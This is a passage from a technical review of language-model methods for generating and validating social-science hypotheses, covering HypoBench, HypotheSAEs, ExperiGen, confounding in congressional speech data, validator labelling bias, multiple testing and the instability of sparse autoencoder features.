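HypoBench has 194 datasets covering seven real tasks and five artificial ones, such as college admissions. The researchers planted the rules in the artificial tasks because nobody knows the full set of right hypotheses for real headlines or reviews, so accurate predictions there don't prove that a method has found them.

On the real tasks, the benchmark measures how well a language model predicts held-out outcomes when given the hypotheses in its prompt. On the artificial tasks, it multiplies the share of planted features that a method finds by a rating of how accurately the method describes their effects. A method that finds three of four features and gets an average rating of 0.8 for its descriptions scores 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. This score doesn't penalize false hypotheses, so a method can score well while proposing many of them.

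With a single planted feature and no noise, the best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 93.8% using HypoGeniC. Its score fell to 40.0% with noise in the outcomes and to 38.3% with many irrelevant features. The models had little trouble with rules that combined two features, but the best score on more complex combinations was 38.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's later o3 reached 52% on a subset of the artificial datasets.

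The models' priors also affected their scores. On the simplest admissions and shoe-sales datasets, models scored over 50% without seeing any data, by guessing plausible rules. When the researchers reversed the admissions rules, so that an F in math led to admission, the models still found most of the simple rules but averaged below 15% on the complex ones. This is a serious weakness in a discovery tool, because the findings social scientists would most value often contradict expectations.

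On the real tasks, HypoGeniC scored between 70.0% and 77.8% on data from new sources, depending on the model, compared with 65.7% to 72.5% for few-shot prompting. Adding summaries of published research raised the range to between 74.9% and 78.0%. A directly trained Llama model scored 77.3%, about the same as the best of these. On data from the original sources, it led by 8.7 points, so the data evidently contained patterns that the hypotheses had missed.

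Later benchmarks also use planted answers. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that a hypothesis can be valid without matching any planted one, and can name the right variables but get the direction of their relationship wrong. HypoBench covers the second case by rating the described effect separately, but it gives no credit for a valid hypothesis that doesn't match a planted one.

### HypotheSAEs: finding features before naming them

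Movva and colleagues released HypotheSAEs in early 2025. Like the economists' procedure, it finds a pattern in the data first and names it afterwards, but a language model does the naming. One of their datasets came from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors and recorded the clicks. The method has three steps:

1. *Learn features.* An embedding model turns each headline into 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on these embeddings re-expresses them as a few active features. It learns without seeing the clicks.
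2. *Select features.* A regression predicts which of two headlines got more clicks. A penalty pushes most features' weights to zero, and the researchers adjust it until exactly 20 features remain.
3. *Name the features.* GPT-4o reads ten headlines that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference. One feature responded strongly to a headline promising "A Big Surprise" and another about a girl who "Stunned People", and weakly to one about cable packages. GPT-4o named it "mentions being surprised or shocked".

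GPT-4o writes three candidate names for each feature, and a cheaper model checks which one best separates texts that activate the feature strongly from texts that activate it weakly. Movva and colleagues proved why this matters. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the separation score of the name can differ from that of the feature by at most

(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the feature or the named concept)

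If a feature is predictive and its name is accurate, the named hypothesis must also be predictive. Precision is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.30, it and the concept each occur in 10% of texts, and precision and recall are both 90%. The score can drop by at most 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the named hypothesis must score at least 0.19.

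The researchers tested four methods, including Zhong's 2024 algorithm, which they call NLParam, and BERTopic, a topic model that groups texts by their embeddings. For the tests with known answers, they marked a Wikipedia article or a congressional bill as positive if it belonged to any of the most common topics, and the methods had to recover those topics. For the real tasks, each method produced 20 hypotheses, and the researchers counted how many remained significant in a joint regression on held-out data.

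| Method | F1: 5 Wikipedia topics | F1: 15 Wikipedia topics | F1: 5 bill topics | Significant of 60, real tasks | Cost on Congress speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 | $0.19 |
| NLParam (Zhong) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs beat BERTopic by an average of 0.06 in F1 and Zhong's algorithm by 0.36. It also found nearly twice as many significant hypotheses as any other method. On the speeches it took 18 minutes, compared with about 15 hours for Zhong's algorithm and almost 10 for HypoGeniC, which also use language models. BERTopic was faster than all three.

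Zhong's algorithm lost partly because the researchers had to cap it at 20,000 texts to stay within their budget. But it also lost on headlines, articles and bills, where the full training sets fit within the cap. Movva and colleagues' main explanation is that the algorithm trains its numerical directions to predict the outcome, and such directions are often hard to put into words. The tests with known answers probably made this worse, because a single direction that mixes all five topics predicts the outcome very well but can't be described in a short phrase. On the speeches, Zhong's algorithm returned vague predicates such as "includes numerical data", while HypotheSAEs returned "criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy".

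Movva and colleagues made some choices that favored their new method, HypotheSAEs. They adjusted how they picked example texts so that its descriptions of Wikipedia articles would be about as specific as the known topics, which should raise its F1. A language model, not people, judged whether each hypothesis was true of the held-out texts. HypotheSAEs also had a smaller lead in predictive accuracy than in significant findings. On headlines, its AUROC was 0.69, against 0.66 for Zhong's algorithm and 0.65 for HypoGeniC.

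HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, explaining 78% of the variation compared with 76%. But one of its strongest predictors was that a review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

Five hypotheses from an earlier study of Upworthy headlines, all checked by human annotators, gave an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five.

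### Known and unknown concepts

These results came out while other researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had tried them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's own representations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a given concept, and that prompting was better at making a model write about one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the technique a lower priority in response to such findings.

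Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these failures all involve concepts that the researcher has chosen in advance. Someone who wants to detect mentions of dogs, for example, can train a classifier or ask a language model. An autoencoder only reconstructs the model's representation, so its features cannot contain more information than that representation and usually contain less. But a researcher who doesn't know which concept to look for needs a long list of candidates to search, and an autoencoder supplies one. The researcher may understand a concept such as surprise without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks.

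The distinction fits the evidence they cite, although one of their two main positive examples is their own HypotheSAEs. It does not show that autoencoders are the best tool for every such search, since prompting did about as well in Kempf and colleagues' comparison of language models.

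## Objections on validity and reliability, and the replies, 2024 to 2026

A natural language predicate can pass a test on held-out data and still mislead its reader. A confounder (a third factor) may produce the pattern, or the validator may mislabel texts. A system that tests thousands of predicates will also find some that pass by luck. Sparse autoencoders are less stable, since their features can change between training runs. Zhong's own systems do not use autoencoders, so this problem affects only successors that do.

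### Confounding: "I ask unanimous consent"

Zhong and colleagues warned that D5 finds correlations, not causes. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) give a concrete case in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, as a criticism of HypotheSAEs. The same reasoning applies to D5, because its validity score also has no controls.

HypotheSAEs had searched speeches in the US Congress for language that separates Republicans from Democrats. According to Sengupta and colleagues, one of its strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Members use the phrase to speed up routine business, which the majority party controls. About 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

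Suppose that members of the majority use the phrase in 16% of their speeches and members of the minority in 5%, whichever party they belong to. Over the whole collection, Republicans use it in 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 5% of speeches, or 15.5%, and Democrats in 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 16%, or 5.6%. D5 would give the phrase a validity score of 0.10. The score would be about the same on held-out speeches, because they have the same mix of sessions, but in sessions with a Democratic majority it would be −0.11.

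ExperiGen, the system that Sengupta and colleagues built, tries to catch such cases by testing a hypothesis several times. One language model, the Generator, proposes the hypothesis. Another, the Experimenter, writes and runs code to test it, and calls on a language model to label features that code can't measure, such as sentiment. The Generator reads the results, then revises the hypothesis or asks for a control. For this phrase, the loop took six steps:

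1. The phrase predicts a Republican speaker, with a coefficient of 0.30.
2. Members who manage routine business use it most.
3. The majority party uses it 3.2 times as often as the minority.
4. Nearly all the speeches come from Republican-majority sessions.
5. In a model with both factors, majority status has a coefficient of 0.28, and party has one of 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.
6. In the 103rd Congress, which had a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more.

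ExperiGen then rejected the hypothesis. The reversal in the 103rd Congress is the best evidence for rejecting it, because party and majority status coincide within any one session, so only sessions with different majorities can separate them. The other numbers are less consistent. A coefficient of 0.30 multiplies the odds of a Republican speaker by 1.35, but a phrase that the majority uses 3.2 times as often should nearly triple them. The paper also describes its data as speeches from 2005 to 2007 in one place and from six Congresses in another. Republicans held both chambers from 2005 to 2007, so speeches from those years alone could not have exposed the confounder.

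### How far to trust ExperiGen

The Experimenter limits how reliable the loop can be. Sengupta and colleagues tested the Experimenter on 20 published findings. With the default model, Qwen3-32B, it correctly validated 70% of the easy findings and 50% of the hard ones, compared with 90% and 70% with OpenAI's o3.

Another case shows both the value and the weakness of the loop. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. ExperiGen found that the first reply succeeded 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%, which systems that use only the text of each reply could not have found. It also found that quick replies did better even after it controlled for 12 features of their quality. But it accepted the hypothesis that replies do best between 30 minutes and two hours after the post, even though its own test had shown success falling steadily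 with time.

Reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's accepted hypotheses, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. On the Congress speeches, they rejected 1 of 23 hypotheses from ExperiGen, 3 of 18 from HypotheSAEs and 3 of 8 from HypoGeniC. These numbers are small, and ExperiGen's researchers were evaluating their own system.

The abstract also gives the number of hypotheses reviewed by senior professors as 25. Five professors each rated five hypotheses from a pool of ten, so there were 25 ratings but at most ten hypotheses. In 88% of the ratings, the professors judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel, but the researchers had drawn the pool from hypotheses they already classed as novel. The share judged worth pursuing is 70% in the abstract and 76% in the text. Only 76% is possible with 25 ratings (19 of them), and it includes answers of "weak yes". The professors did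 not rate hypotheses from people or other systems, so the figures have no baseline.

On image memorability, a model using ExperiGen's hypotheses picked the more memorable of two similar images 60.1% of the time. With hypotheses from HypoGeniC or HypotheSAEs, it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while a model trained for the task reached 75.0%. ExperiGen's hypotheses therefore capture some of what makes an image memorable, but not most of it. The hypothesis that nature and objects are more memorable than people, which the paper lists as novel, contradicts VisDiff's findings and earlier research on memory.

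The strongest evidence comes from an experiment, because random assignment removes confounding. ExperiGen had analyzed a consumer brand's web forms and suggested that centered forms with a soft shadow get more sign-ups. The company sent half its traffic to a page with that design and half to the existing page. The new page got 15,100 sign-ups and the existing one got 3,400, a difference of 344%. The new design worked on that site, but the experiment can't separate the effect of centering from that of the shadow. It also tested only one of ExperiGen's many hypotheses.

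### Letting the researcher name the confounder

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) raise the objection against Zhong's papers by name, and against HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs. All these methods favor predicates that separate two whole collections. In their example, members of one party may mention national parks more because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

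Their remedy starts from a covariate, a recorded property such as date or topic, which the researcher chooses. They keep the autoencoder features of HypotheSAEs and change how the regression selects among them, in one of two ways:

- *Reweighting* sorts the texts into groups by covariate, subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, and gives rare groups more weight.
- *Interaction* lets a feature have a different effect in each group, so the regression can find one whose effect changes direction.

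In the worked example above, reweighting by majority party would average 0.11 and −0.11 to zero and drop the phrase, while interaction would probably keep it and show the reversal.

Xu and colleagues tested both on congressional bill summaries with planted differences. The table gives F1 scores, with an upper reference from a model that saw examples of the right contrast:

| Planted problem | Ordinary selection | Reweighting | Interaction | Upper reference |
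|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant topics are rare in one collection | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Difference changes direction over time | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Each method helps only with a particular problem, so the researcher needs some idea in advance of which problem the data have. Including the covariates in a language model's prompt did not reliably help.

On real speeches and transcripts of math lessons, two experts per dataset rated the hypotheses that only one method had found. Hypotheses from reweighting averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness and those from ordinary selection averaged 2.50, but there were only five from each. The covariate for the speeches was whether they discussed policy or procedure, and procedural talk remained prominent in both sets of results. Neither method can correct for a covariate that nobody names. ExperiGen may propose one unprompted, but it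 still needs data that record it.

### When the validator mislabels texts

Suppose a predicate is true of a share p_A of collection A and p_B of collection B. The validator says yes to a share *s* of the texts for which it is true (the true-positive rate) and to a share *f* of those for which it is false (the false-positive rate). If both rates are the same in each collection, the validator says yes to this share of A:

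s × p_A + f × (1 − p_A) = f + (s − f) × p_A

The formula for B is the same with p_B. Subtracting one from the other cancels the first *f* and leaves the measured validity score:

measured score = (s − f) × (p_A − p_B)

In the earlier legroom example, the real difference was 30% − 14%, or 0.16. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 10%, the validator outputs yes for 34% of one group and 21.2% of the other, so the measured difference is 0.128. This is the real difference multiplied by *s* − *f*, which cannot exceed 1, so such errors never inflate a difference. Sengupta and colleagues saw this effect when they randomly flipped 20% of ExperiGen's labels, which multiplies differences by 0.6. The number of significant hypotheses about headlines fell from 18 to 12.

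D5's scores erred in the opposite direction, averaging 0.29 from the model and 0.12 from people, so they need another explanation.

Scoring hypotheses on the same texts used to generate them favors those that fit by chance, but the size of the collections, about 17,000 texts on average, should limit this effect. If the validator scored all of the roughly 8,500 texts in each half, the standard error of a difference would be at most 0.008. Chance might then add about 0.02 in a typical collection, a small part of the 0.17 gap.

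Hedged answers from the crowdworkers could also have lowered the human scores. If cautious raters average 0.7 when a predicate is true of a text and 0.3 when it is false, the human score is only 0.4 times the real difference, enough to turn 0.29 into 0.12. Hedging should shrink every score by a similar factor, but the human score was 78% of the model's for headlines about coronavirus and only 20% for vivid imagery in poems. Some of that spread may be noise, because the samples had at most 200 texts.

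Errors that differ between collections would explain the spread better. Suppose the validator counts any complaint about seats as a complaint about legroom, and the low-price airline gets more of them. Its false-positive rate might be 30% for that airline and 10% for the other. It would then mark 48% of the low-price airline's reviews and 21.2% of the other's as matches, giving a score of 0.27 instead of 0.16. Choosing predicates with high scores makes this worse, because it favors predicates whose scores the validator's mistakes happen to raise, and such mistakes recur on new texts. These errors are probably the main cause, with hedged answers contributing, but the published scores are not enough to determine the share of each.

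### Human labels and leaked training data

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out what economists should require before trusting a model's labels. D5's scores are a case of what they call estimation, in which a model's labels stand in for careful human reading, although they do not criticize Zhong's papers. When their regression result is applied to two collections, A and B, the bias equals the average labelling error in A minus the average error in B. In the legroom example, the bias is 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11.

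A highly accurate model can still produce a biased result if its errors are correlated with the variable under study. When Ludwig and colleagues changed the model or the prompt in studies of bills and financial headlines, the estimated effects changed in size and sometimes in sign.

Their solution is for people to label a random sample of the texts. The researcher uses the sample to estimate the bias, then subtracts that estimate from the result for the whole collection. In simulations with 5,000 bills, 250 human labels removed nearly all the bias, and 125 gave similar results. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone.

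D5's crowdworkers had already labelled 21 discoveries in this way, but the researchers used the labels to replace the model's score, not to correct it. Labelling all 3,296 discoveries at the same price per discovery would have cost about $235,000. Human labels are practical for a short list of findings that someone intends to use, but not for every candidate.

For prediction, Ludwig and colleagues require that the model was not trained on the researcher's data. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, and it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore anything after the bill's date lowered this only to 330. The safest remedy is to use a model with published weights and test it on documents that appeared after its release. Confidential documents or a random sample from a defined collection can also work.

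They also treat hypothesis generation as prediction, since a model may repeat a published idea it memorized in training. For systems like Zhong's, this casts more doubt on claims of discovery than on claims of validity. A memorized hypothesis can still be true of the data, but finding it is weak evidence that the system would do well on an unfamiliar subject.

### Many tests at once

D5 proposed 60 hypotheses in each direction for each of its 675 problems and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. If all 81,000 were false, about 81 would pass by chance, which is few compared with the 3,296 discoveries. But this calculation assumes the p-values are valid, and D5 computed them on the same texts that had suggested the hypotheses. ExperiGen divides its significance threshold by the number of steps in one loop, but not by the number of loops. Thirty loops, each with an overall threshold of 5%,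 could accept one or two false hypotheses on average, so a later test on held-out data is important.

Autoencoders make the problem larger because they supply thousands of features. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example in which an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 features. Even if tests at the usual 5% level found all 100, they would also flag 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so about 83% of the findings would be false.

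Carlson's method uses an autoencoder already trained on other data. It marks each feature as present or absent in each text, tests every feature, and only then uses a language model to name those that pass. Because nobody chooses features by looking at the results, researchers have less opportunity to search for an answer they like.

The method limits the chance of making *k* or more false findings, where the researcher chooses *k*. If *k* is 5 and the limit is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance of four or fewer false findings. Four errors would matter little among 100 findings but would make a list of six unreliable. D5 controlled a different measure, the false discovery rate, across the 21 hypotheses that people checked.

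Features often occur together, so treating their tests as independent would be wrong, and guarding against the worst possible overlap would miss many real effects. Carlson uses a procedure that estimates the overlap by resampling the data, which Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf had developed for a fixed number of tests. Carlson proved that it also works with far more features than texts, provided the sample is reasonably large and *k* is small.

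The guarantee does not cover the names the model gives to features. If a feature responds to several kinds of complaint and the model names it "mentions legroom", the test may be sound even though the name is wrong. Carlson therefore scores each name on texts set aside for this. The guarantee also requires features chosen independently of the data under test. Predicates that a proposer wrote after reading the same texts don't meet this requirement, so they need to be tested on held-out data.

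### Features that change between training runs

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings, but different random starting values, can learn quite different features. Choi, Lim and colleagues measured this in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) on CLIP, the image model that VisDiff used as its validator. They trained autoencoders with 12,288 features three times each. In a standard type of autoencoder, only about 4,000 features had close matches in the other runs.

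Choi and colleagues blame the encoder, the part that decides in a single step which features are active. Their replacement finds the best combination of features separately for each input, then updates the features, and it penalizes near-duplicates. With this method, about 9,000 features recurred across runs, and some were more specific than the standard ones. For example, the standard method had one feature for beer bottles where theirs had several, for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

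Across four image and language models, the features from Choi and colleagues' method were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% more consistent than the best of them. Its advantage was larger (13.3%) in how consistently the features responded to the same inputs. The method takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models, not on the text embeddings that HypotheSAEs uses. Other groups have tried keeping features close to the data or controlling the angles between features.

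Carlson used a published autoencoder, which makes the analysis simpler to reproduce because anyone can rerun it with the same features. A different autoencoder might produce a different list of hypotheses, so a pattern's absence from one run is poor evidence that the pattern is absent from the data. A different list would not make a finding false, because each hypothesis is tested on held-out data regardless of where it came from.
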